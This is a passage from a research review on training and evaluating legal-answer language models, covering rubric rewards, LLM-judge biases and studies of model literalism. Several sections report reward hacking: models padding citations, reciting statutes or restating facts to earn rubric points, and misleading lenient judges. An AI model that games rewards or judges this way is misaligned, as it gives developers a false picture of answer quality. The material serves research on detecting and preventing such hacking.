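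Every 100 training steps, the researchers test the model on a separate development set. If the best score so far has improved by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, they switch off the active auxiliary reward. They then restore the model and the rest of the training state to the point where the model scored best under that reward, and switch on the next reward. Restoring the earlier version matters because switching off a reward doesn't undo habits the model has already learned from it.

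In the citation experiment, LABPO held citations to 4.27 per answer, and the provision score rose to 0.681. The LABPO model earned a lower authenticity reward than the model trained with that reward always on, so a developer who compared the two by that reward alone would pick the wrong one.

The researchers also compared training methods by the average score on all of ChJGBench's tasks:

| Training | Average score |
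|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.7667 |
| GRPO, primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| GRPO, primary and all six auxiliary rewards | 0.7671 |
| LABPO without restoring earlier versions | 0.7718 |
| LABPO | 0.7786 |

Keeping all six auxiliary rewards on did no better than using the primary rewards alone, but the difference between the two runs is too small to show that the auxiliary rewards did harm. In a separate test, five LABPO runs that differed only in the order of the auxiliary rewards had a standard deviation of 0.0027. LABPO's gain over fine-tuning, 0.0119, is more convincing but still modest.

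LABPO doesn't change the faulty formula but limits how long the model trains on it. It can respond only to harm that lowers or stalls the development score. Repeating a citation doesn't change the set of provisions the model cites, so a model could keep padding its reasoning while the score improved for other reasons. The model trained with LABPO still made about a third more citations than the fine-tuned one. Random variation could also delay the switch, since it can raise the best score so far by 0.0005.

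Using one auxiliary reward at a time creates another gap. The consistency reward gives 1 if the cited statutes directly support the conclusion, 0.5 if they might support it, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant. It could therefore penalise an irrelevant quotation, but it is off while the authenticity reward is on. Once the consistency reward is on, no auxiliary reward checks whether the quotations are genuine.

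Returning to earlier versions can also add up to 80% more training steps, not counting the extra tests. Hu and colleagues tried the method only on models with about 8 billion parameters, and they note that developers still have to design the rewards themselves.

### Rubric points for quoting the statute

A rubric that scores statutes separately from their application can reward recitation, even if it counts each citation only once. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores legal answers this way. It has 850 questions on Chinese law, 750 of which ask for an analysis of a realistic case. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which give a case analysis points for its conclusion, its account of the facts, its reasoning and the statutes it cites.

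In one example, a couple divorces but goes on living together, and the question is who owns their lottery winnings. The rubric gives up to 10 points for the conclusion, 20 for the facts, 30 for the analysis and 20 for the statutes. The answer gets 5 points for citing article 308 of the Civil Code and none for article 303, which it doesn't mention. It scores 49 out of 80 in total. A judge without the rubric gave the same answer 76.5, so the rubric made the grading much stricter.

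The same weights would give the recitation in the example of the tenant with the friend's dog all 20 points for statutes, a quarter of the total, because it quotes the correct subsections, 1 and 2. It would earn these points without saying whether the tenant needs a permit. If it also restated the facts ("You minded a friend's dog for 10 hours"), it would earn 40 points, or half the total. The bare answer "You need no permit" is correct but would earn 10.

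Points for facts are particularly easy to earn. When Shi and colleagues tested 24 released models, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters earned 90% of the fact points, close to the best result of 92%, but only 45% of the reasoning points and 24% of the statute points. Even the best model earned only 54% of the statute points, so finding the right articles was hard. Copying them would be much easier in a system that puts the relevant sections in the prompt, as the Thai researchers' system did.

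The benchmark's designers wanted to reward more than restating the law, so they gave reasoning the most weight. On some questions, an answer gets credit for its reasoning only if the steps come in the right order. An answer that only restates the law therefore can't get a high score, but 40 points out of 80 may still beat the group's average on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

### Making points depend on one another

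Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address a related flaw in rubrics. A standard rubric reward adds up the points for each criterion, even when one criterion depends on another that the answer failed to meet. An answer might get credit for a well-organised argument that rests on the wrong provision. The researchers call this false credit propagation.

Their method, GEAR, represents the criteria as a graph, in which an arrow from one criterion to another means that the second depends on the first. A language model draws the graph from the question and the rubric before training starts. During training, an LLM judge gives each criterion i a score p_i between 0 and 1, and GEAR adjusts it:

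q_i = p_i · Π [q_j + (1 − q_j) · λ_ji]

The product, Π, has one factor for each criterion j on which i depends. The factor is 1 if j is fully met. If j fails completely, the factor is λ_ji, which is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if j determines whether i applies. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical warning applies only to answers that give medical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the sum of the positive weights.

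According to the instructions for drawing the graph, in legal questions the facts and the statutes often support the reasoning, and the reasoning often supports the conclusion. Suppose the reasoning depends strongly on both the facts and the statutes, and the conclusion depends weakly on the reasoning. The table applies this graph to the example of the friend's dog, using the weights from the lottery example. It assumes a lenient judge that gives the misapplied citation full marks for reasoning because the argument is coherent.

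| Answer | Simple sum, out of 80 | GEAR, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with the facts and subsections 1 and 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Misapplied citation to subsection 3, with the facts | 60 | 33 |
| Recitation, with the facts | 40 | 40 |
| Recitation alone | 20 | 20 |
| "You need no permit" | 10 | 6 |

GEAR nearly halves the score of the misapplied citation, because the failure on statutes reduces the credit for reasoning, which reduces the credit for the conclusion. The recitations keep all their points, since the criteria for facts and statutes don't depend on other criteria. The recitation that includes the facts now scores higher than the misapplied citation.

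In this example, GEAR can discount either the recitation or the misapplied citation, but not both, because the graph can't contain loops. Reversing one arrow, so that the statute points depended strongly on the reasoning, would cut the recitation's score from 20 to 4. But the reasoning could then no longer depend on the statutes, so the misapplied citation would regain its 60 points.

### Results on PLawBench

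Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 200 case analyses from PLawBench and tested them on another 50. They compared GEAR with the simple sum and with an all-or-nothing rule that cancels a criterion's points when a criterion it depends on fails. Qwen3-8B scored the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the final answers. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

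| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| GEAR | 75.2 | 76.9 |

The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain GEAR's advantage. The advantage remained when the researchers used Gemini and the benchmark's own grading prompt, with the two models averaging 74.4 under GEAR and 68.1 under the simple sum.

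When a criterion's prerequisite had failed, the criterion still contributed an average of 9.2% of the rubric's total with the simple sum, compared with 0.3% with GEAR. But GEAR also reduced credit that answers deserved. When a criterion and its prerequisite were both met, GEAR kept only 27% of the credit in the automatic measurement, though it kept 65% in a smaller set of cases that people had labelled.

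These totals don't show whether the models applied the law better, because Lv and colleagues report one score for the whole benchmark rather than separate scores for conclusions, facts, reasoning and statutes. A model would score higher if it learned to restate the facts more fully or to reason better. Lv and colleagues also give no score for either model before training, so these results don't show how much difference the training made or which kinds of answer became more common.

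A comparison with the released models gives some reason for caution. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which also used a Gemini model as judge, the best of the 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 68.0 on case analysis, and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.9. With the simple sum, the two small models matched Claude after training on 200 cases, and with GEAR they beat it by 6 points. The comparison is loose because the test questions were different and the judges may have been too. But it is at least as plausible that the small models learned what the rubrics reward as that they became better at legal analysis than a much stronger model.

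Lv and colleagues got some of GEAR's benefit without a graph by writing each condition into the criterion itself and using the simple sum. Across PLawBench and two benchmarks for medicine and writing, this raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording could also deal with recitation. Instead of "quotes subsection 2", a criterion could be "quotes subsection 2 and compares its 24 hours with the tenant's 10". The judge would then have to detect when an answer meets only half of the criterion.

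### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that judges often miss this. They trained models on medical and science questions, with one LLM judge checking the answers against rubrics. Three stronger judges from different model families then graded the results, so that the findings wouldn't depend on any one judge.

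This design separates two ways a rubric reward can fail. In verifier failure, the training judge gives credit for a criterion that the stronger judges mark as unmet. When the rubric's design is at fault, the stronger judges also mark the criteria as met, but judges that grade without a rubric rate the answer worse overall.

With weak training judges, the reward rose a lot during training, but much of the gain disappeared when the stronger judges applied the same rubrics. The problem grew as training went on. Three kinds of mistake kept recurring, and each has a plausible equivalent in the case of the dog statute:

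| The judge's mistake | Possible example with the dog statute |
|---|---|
| Giving full credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion | The criterion asks for subsection 2 and a comparison with the tenant's 10 hours. The answer only quotes subsection 2. |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | The answer quotes the 24-hour rule, and the judge fills in the conclusion that the tenant needs no permit. |
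| Accepting a loose match in topic | The criterion asks for the rescue rule in subsection 4. The answer mentions the exemption in subsection 3. |

The first two would give a recitation credit for work the judge did itself. A recitation supplies the correct rule, and a judge who knows the facts can easily complete the argument. Stronger training judges made such mistakes much less often, but still made some.

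A better judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. In these experiments, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model did better on completeness and on criteria that only require something to be present. It did worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

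The same weakness would probably reward recitation. A rubric item for quoting subsection 1 checks only whether the quotation is present, and an answer can always add another quotation. Unless the rubric deducts points for irrelevant or wrong statements, the extra material does not lower the score. But quoting more law in a legal answer is not the same as mentioning more symptoms in a medical one, and these experiments can't show how often a legal model would add quotations to raise its score.

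The researchers also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need another judge, and calculated a "self-internalization gap" from the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The gap tracked the stronger judges' scores and showed when a model trained with a weak judge had stopped improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions an earlier study, by He and colleagues, in which models misled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. The legal equivalent would be a model ending its answer by declaring that it has applied every relevant subsection.

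*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training with a second, stronger judge from another model family, which regrades the model's answers every 20 training steps. The researchers track the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. They caution that the stronger judge can be wrong too. This monitoring would reveal a training judge that gives recitations credit for reasoning. It wouldn't reveal a problem with the statute points, because both judges would correctly mark the answer as quoting the right subsection.

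Their remedy, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, is to randomly omit some criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. A recitation would still earn its statute points whenever the statute criterion was included. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faulty rubrics before training, which seems more promising against recitation because the fault is in the criterion itself.

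### No direct test of recitation in law

None of these experiments isolates recitation in law. Hu and colleagues measured how often a model repeated its citations, but not whether it stopped applying them. Lv and colleagues trained on legal rubrics but reported only total scores. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from the rubric's, but they studied medicine and science.

A method from general machine learning could fill this gap. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give an LLM judge a known bias, then train a model using that judge's scores as the reward. Because they know the bias, they can see when the reward begins to diverge from the quality of the answers. They compare biases by how easily a model discovers them and how much reward it can gain from them.

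For law, researchers could train two copies of the same model on questions that a statute settles. The judge for one copy would give points for any correct quotation, and the judge for the other would give them only if the answer also compared the provision with the facts. Lawyers who didn't know which model had written which answer would count the recitations before and after training. If recitations became more common only under the first judge, the points for quotation would be the likely cause. Running the experiment with and without the statute in the prompt would show whether the effect is larger when the model can copy the text.

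## What judges and reward models favour

An experiment like that would give the judge a bias on purpose. Developers who use an ordinary LLM judge or reward model don't know in advance which biases it has. If it gives extra credit for something a model can fake, such as an authoritative tone or a long list of citations, training may reward that feature instead of the legal work. Showing that this happens in law would take evidence for three separate claims:

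- The evaluator gives higher scores to answers that have the feature.
- A model trained on those scores learns to produce the feature.
- The model's legal answers get worse as a result.

Sahoo and Shenk's experiment supports all three, but its reward was a formula that counted citations, jargon and words. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models that exploited LLM judges, but on medical and science questions. Studies of evaluators usually test only whether a feature changes their scores, without training another model on those scores.

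### Swapping the labels on two answers

The usual design keeps the answers fixed, changes one cue that shouldn't matter, and counts how many verdicts change. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each pair and give a brief reason. Below the two texts, the prompt described where each came from, for example "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

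GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 62 of 100 pairs when the first had the expert label and the second came from an "unknown source". With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 44. The 18-point difference is a net figure, so more than 18 verdicts may have changed. For example, 25 could have moved towards the expert label and 7 away from it.

Labelling one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 mattered even more, shifting GPT-4o's choices by 30 points and Gemini's by 16. On the factual questions, GPT-4o also favoured human over AI authorship, but only by 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Both judges' reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never to the labels.

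*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Gender and ethnicity had little effect, but education had a large one. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model's choices between stories shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author, yet the model mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations. On factual questions, the same model mentioned education in 76% of its explanations and ethnicity in 46%, although the ethnicity label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A developer who looks for reward hacking by reading a judge's explanations could therefore miss a strong bias or suspect one that barely exists.

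Both studies treat any effect of a label as a fault, which is debatable. An answer about tenancy law dated 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one dated 2025, so a judge with no other way to check might reasonably prefer the newer one. But this reasoning doesn't apply to short stories, and a reward that depends on the label is easy to exploit even if the label is usually informative.

It is less clear whether a model in training could exploit this bias. The researchers put the labels in the judge's prompt, outside the answers, so a model that writes only the answer can't change them. The model could claim expertise in its answer, for example by opening with "As a housing lawyer with 20 years' experience", but neither study tested such claims. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

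### Citations the judge can't open

Citations are easier to fake, because they are part of the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations affect choices between answers to scientific questions. Its main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers with the preferences of 102 researchers. Four language models also judged the same pairs. The human evaluators could open the cited sources, while the models saw only the answers.

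They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

D = −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i)

where p_i is the share of the citations that go to source i. If each subsection of the dog statute counts as a source, an answer that cites subsections 1 and 2 once each has a diversity of 1. Citing all four subsections once raises it to 2, even if two of them are irrelevant. Citing subsection 2 four times and nothing else gives 0.

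The answers already existed, so the researchers couldn't change one feature at a time. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

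| Evaluator | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the humans did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to compare answers, strongly disfavoured extra citations, while two of the others showed no clear preference.

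If legal judges behave the same way, they might discourage the habit Hu and colleagues observed of repeating the same provision, since repetition lowers citation diversity and raises the citation count. But they might encourage a model to cite many different provisions, relevant or not. Three of the four judges also preferred length, so legal judges like them would favour padding.

In a second dataset, ResearchQA, human evaluators favoured diverse citations by 11.7 points, more than any of the models did, though the dataset has only 169 usable pairs. The human evaluators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the answer's own reference list, and the models showed no effect that strong. LLM judges therefore don't always favour diverse citations more than people do, but they may be worse at detecting faulty ones.

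These effects are correlations. An answer with diverse citations may be better in ways the regression doesn't capture, so a model that simply added sources might gain less than the effects in the table. To test the judges' reactions more directly, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the rest of the text unchanged. Wrong years and scrambled titles made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to the wrong source, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for just two judges.

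The judges also reacted more to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. They may have recognised some papers and known their real dates, or marked down sources that looked old. In either case, they detected errors visible in the text more readily than a mismatch between a citation and its source, and a misapplied legal citation has no visible error.

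### When the law has changed

A citation can also be accurate but out of date. Suppose the legislature cut the limit in subsection 2 from 24 hours to 8. The tenant who minds a friend's dog for 10 hours would now need a permit, and an answer quoting the old subsection would be wrong. A check like Hu and colleagues' authenticity reward would still accept the quotation if its database held the old text. A developer might add an LLM judge to catch such errors.

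Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges can do this. They used internet standards instead of statutes because the publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a question about which document specified a given subject on a given date, and a wrong answer that cited the replaced document. They also wrote correct answers for comparison. One gave the same citation for an earlier date, when the document was still current. Another cited a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

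The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence announcing that one had replaced the other. In some versions they also received a line from an amendment record. A catch counted only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason for the error. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, though a simple lookup program would do as well.

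The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Shown with the two documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
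| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Of the 77 errors that the judges missed when the record listed the document as in force, the judges raised no objection to 75. A second random choice of deletions gave similar results. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but every judge still did worse with it than with no record.

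The warning restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 never objected to a document that a newer one had only updated when it had the unqualified record, but with the warning it objected to 8 of 48, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on their own reading of the documents, rather than weighing the two.

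Counting only the errors a judge catches can hide a crude shortcut, such as objecting to old documents in general. A Qwen model took this shortcut in an earlier pilot. It caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of 48 citations that were correct for the date in the question. A judge like this would be harmful in law, where an answer often depends on the rules in force when the events took place.

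In this study, the judges with a faulty record accepted the outdated document, though they didn't favour it. A model that learned the old 24-hour rule from older texts could therefore keep using it without losing any reward.

Shah and colleagues also tried a legal version with Indian regulations on rooftop solar power, but its answer key was unreliable. Human reviewers disagreed with the key's outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases, so the researchers report the results only descriptively. The internet standards may be an easier test than law because a new standard usually repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, which makes the replacement easy to guess. It also replaces a whole document, whereas a legislature may change one number in one subsection.

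### Reward models trained for law

A developer can also train an evaluator for legal answers instead of relying on a general one. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this with 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They put each question in six prompts, three with the passage that answers it and nine distracting passages, and three with only distracting passages. Four language models answered every prompt, producing 2,400 answers.

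An LLM judge then labelled the answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preference pairs. If the prompt contained the right passage, an attempt to answer ranked above an abstention. Between two attempts, the one with better support in the passages ranked higher. Correctness broke ties on support, and completeness broke any ties that remained. If the right passage was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempt, and no other criterion applied.

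This rule could favour recitation in some cases. An answer about the friend's dog that only recites the statute is fully supported, although it reaches no conclusion. Another answer might apply subsection 2 correctly but add an unsupported remark about fines. Because the rule puts support before correctness, the recitation would win if the judge counted it as an attempt to answer.

Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 were decided by whether to answer at all, 56 by correctness and 38 by completeness. The data therefore mostly teach a model when to abstain, and they cover only one reason for abstaining, a missing passage. In the two-day visit case, the question would still be open even if the prompt contained the whole section.

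Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train ordinary language models on such pairs and then used them as evaluators. An answer's score is the probability that the model gives to it, on a logarithmic scale:

score = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each term is negative or zero, so a longer answer tends to score lower. In the cases with missing passages, the preferred abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104. If the average term were −0.5, the abstention would score −6 and the answer −52, whatever they contained. When the right passage was present, the abstention was again much shorter but was the wrong choice, so length could favour the right choice in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

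To deal with this, the researchers used the model Ministral-8B to rewrite abstentions and rejected answers, bringing their length and structure closer to those of the preferred answers. On the legal test, they also divided each score by the number of tokens. The table shows how often two models scored the preferred answer higher on 280 legal pairs. The general pairs come from the ContextualJudgeBench benchmark.

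| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, with balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, with balanced lengths | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than the general ones, while the rewritten pairs raised accuracy by about 20 points. Franzone and colleagues conclude that differences in length had hidden what the pairs were meant to teach. But the test pairs had been rewritten in the same way as the training pairs, so the models may partly have learned to recognise rewritten text. Balancing the lengths brought no improvement on the general benchmark, which gives some support to this suspicion. Ministral-8B scored 73.7% there after training with the original legal pairs and an average of 72.0% with the rewritten ones.

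The clearest gain on that benchmark was in cases where the prompt didn't contain enough information. Ministral-8B preferred the abstention in 30% of them before training and 78% afterwards. When the information was sufficient, it also preferred an answer more often, rising from 74% to 93%, so it hadn't simply learned to favour abstention. Skywork-Reward-8B, an existing reward model, preferred the abstention in only 2% of the cases with insufficient information. Training a legal model on scores like Skywork's would probably encourage it to invent answers.

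The test closest to applying a statute covers US housing law. It gives the evaluator an extract from a statute and a yes-or-no question, and the evaluator has to score the right conclusion above the wrong one. Before training, Ministral-8B chose "yes" almost every time. After training, it was right on 61% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 74% of those whose answer was "no". After the same kind of training, two Qwen models were right on only 55% and 53% of questions overall, hardly better than guessing. A reward from such an evaluator would be a poor measure of whether an answer had applied the statute correctly.

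Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether their models write better legal answers, or whether a model trained on their scores would. No legal experts checked the labels, but three other LLM judges mostly agreed with them.

### Literalist phrasing

The claim that reward models or LLM judges prefer literalist phrasing in legal answers is a conjecture, since it appears not to have been tested directly. The label-swapping design could be adapted to test it. Researchers could write two answers about the stray with the same length, number of citations and confident tone, one applying subsection 4 and the other applying the 30 hours literally. A judge would compare them twice, first with the full statute and then with subsection 4 deleted. The literalist answer is wrong under the first version and right under the second, so a judge that applied the statute would change its verdict, while one that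 favoured literal phrasing would choose the literalist answer both times.

Some existing results make the conjecture plausible. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 errors their best evaluator made on the general benchmark. In 55% of them, it gave a higher score to an answer with only the main conclusion than to one that also set out points such as exceptions and qualifications. A literalist answer about the stray leaves out an exception in the same way, and may benefit from being shorter.

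By contrast, the judges that Hou and colleagues tested favoured diverse citations, and most favoured longer answers. These preferences would favour a faithful answer about the stray, which has to deal with subsections 1, 2 and 4, over a literalist one, which needs only the first two. But neither result concerns literalism itself. A literalist answer can be long, cite all four subsections and still dismiss subsection 4 because the section doesn't define "rescue".

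## Whether models read rules too literally

If training rewards literal phrasing, released models might read rules more literally than people do. Several experiments found that such models follow the law much more strictly than human judges do. However, most of these experiments tested for formalism, which doesn't necessarily involve reading rules literally.

### Formalism and literalism

A formalist decides a case by the legal rule rather than by sympathy for the parties or a sense of fairness, while a literalist misreads the rule by ignoring what qualifies its words.

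Suppose a recently widowed tenant keeps a dog for company without a permit. No exception in the dog statute covers her, so a formalist and a literalist would both say that she needed one, while a sympathetic judge might look for a reason to excuse her. In the case of the stray, the formalist applies subsection 4 and concludes that the tenant needed no permit, while the literalist considers only the 30 hours and concludes that the tenant did. An experiment that varies only how sympathetic a party seems can therefore detect formalism but not literalism.

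### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Earlier researchers had given the same task to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The case came in four versions, which differed in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

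Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students showed the same pattern, while the judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study drafted by the AI model Claude and edited by the two researchers, describes some of the prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

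Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, concerns a driver who injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift. The judge must decide which of two states' laws governs the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing doctrine was a rule or a standard. A rule ties the answer to a definite fact, for example "apply the law of the state where the accident happened". A standard calls for judgement, for example "apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute". GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in every case, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges.

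Choosing between the two states at random would give 50%. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but it concedes that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows. Such discretion can't explain departures from a rule, and the judges did not do clearly better under the rule than under the standard. Some of their departures were mistakes. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described judges who occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

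Neither experiment included a case in which a rule's words conflicted with its definitions, exceptions or purpose. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply a doctrine consistently, at least in one contrived case, but is no evidence of how it would treat subsection 4.

### Law or justice, but not both

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested formalism on a larger scale. They ran six experiments and collected about 50,000 decisions on short fictional cases in which following the rule could conflict with doing justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

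People balanced the legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, made them somewhat less formalist. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, but they tested only GPT-4o on a single case.

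These results suggest that the models can set a rule aside, since they did so when the instructions called for it. When a tenant asks what the dog statute requires, a model is mostly right to ignore whether the result is just. The inability to balance law and fairness would matter more if the statute itself required balancing. If a subsection said that a landlord "may not unreasonably refuse a permit", fairness would be part of the rule, and a model that treats law and fairness as alternatives might apply it badly.

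The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same with 25 questions about what is reasonable, though the models' answers tracked human judgements fairly well. Consistency is usually good when applying a statute, since similar tenants should get similar answers. But if a consistent model misreads subsection 4, it will give nearly every tenant who shelters a stray the same wrong answer.

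### When a rule's words and purpose conflict

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing literalism. They used short stories that varied separately whether someone broke a rule's words and whether they defeated its purpose. In one of the four scenarios, a restaurant owner puts up a sign reading "No Dogs Permitted" to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers.

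| Visitor | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, with an unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill, with a naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve, dining with colleagues | No | No |

The other scenarios concern vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the first study, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each story broke the rule. Some rated stories that earlier researchers had published. Others rated matching stories that Nunes and colleagues wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

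Both a rule's words and its purpose affected every model's ratings. On the published stories, breaking the words raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. On the new stories, the effects were 2.6 to 3.5 points for the words and 2.4 to 3.2 for the purpose. Breaking the words raised people's ratings by 3.1 points on the published stories and 2.8 on the new ones. On the published stories, every model therefore gave the words at least as much weight as people did.

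A second study tested newer and smaller models: Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. In every condition, both a rule's wording and its purpose still affected the models' ratings, and the wording mattered more. The models' average ratings correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78).

These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because the words and the purpose agree in half of the cases. Suppose that breaking the words raises people's ratings by 3 points, defeating the purpose raises them by 2, and nothing else affects them. A model whose ratings depended only on the words would still correlate with people's ratings at 3 / √(3² + 2²), or about 0.83. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence against literalism.

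Some models look worse in a third study, which required a yes-or-no verdict. It tested whether models respond to time pressure as people do, so the prompt claimed either that the model had only four seconds to answer or that it had to reflect for 15 seconds. The table shows how often two of the models said that someone had broken the rule when its words and purpose conflicted.

| Model and instruction | Only the words broken | Only the purpose defeated |
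|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |

Choosing between a rule's wording and its purpose, Claude almost always followed the wording, while Gemini was more evenly divided. A model can therefore give some weight to purpose on a seven-point scale and still reach the literal verdict when it has to choose. Claude's verdicts look like a stronger version of a human tendency, since people also favour the wording when they have time to think. When people were made to wait before answering, conflict with the wording raised the share who found a violation by about 66 percentage points, compared with 24 for conflict with the purpose.

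It is also debatable whether a verdict against Derek is literalism. The purpose of the restaurant's rule appears in the story but not on the sign, so a textualist could follow every word of the rule, conclude that Derek broke it, and say that the owner should write a better one. Reasoning the same way about the stray would mean ignoring subsection 4. The experiment shows how models weigh an unenacted purpose, but they might treat an enacted purpose or exception differently.

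Longer reasoning, which might help a model notice that a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, had no detectable effect on most of the reasoning models that Nunes and colleagues tested. Only GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose when they reasoned for longer.

### Close calls and small changes of wording

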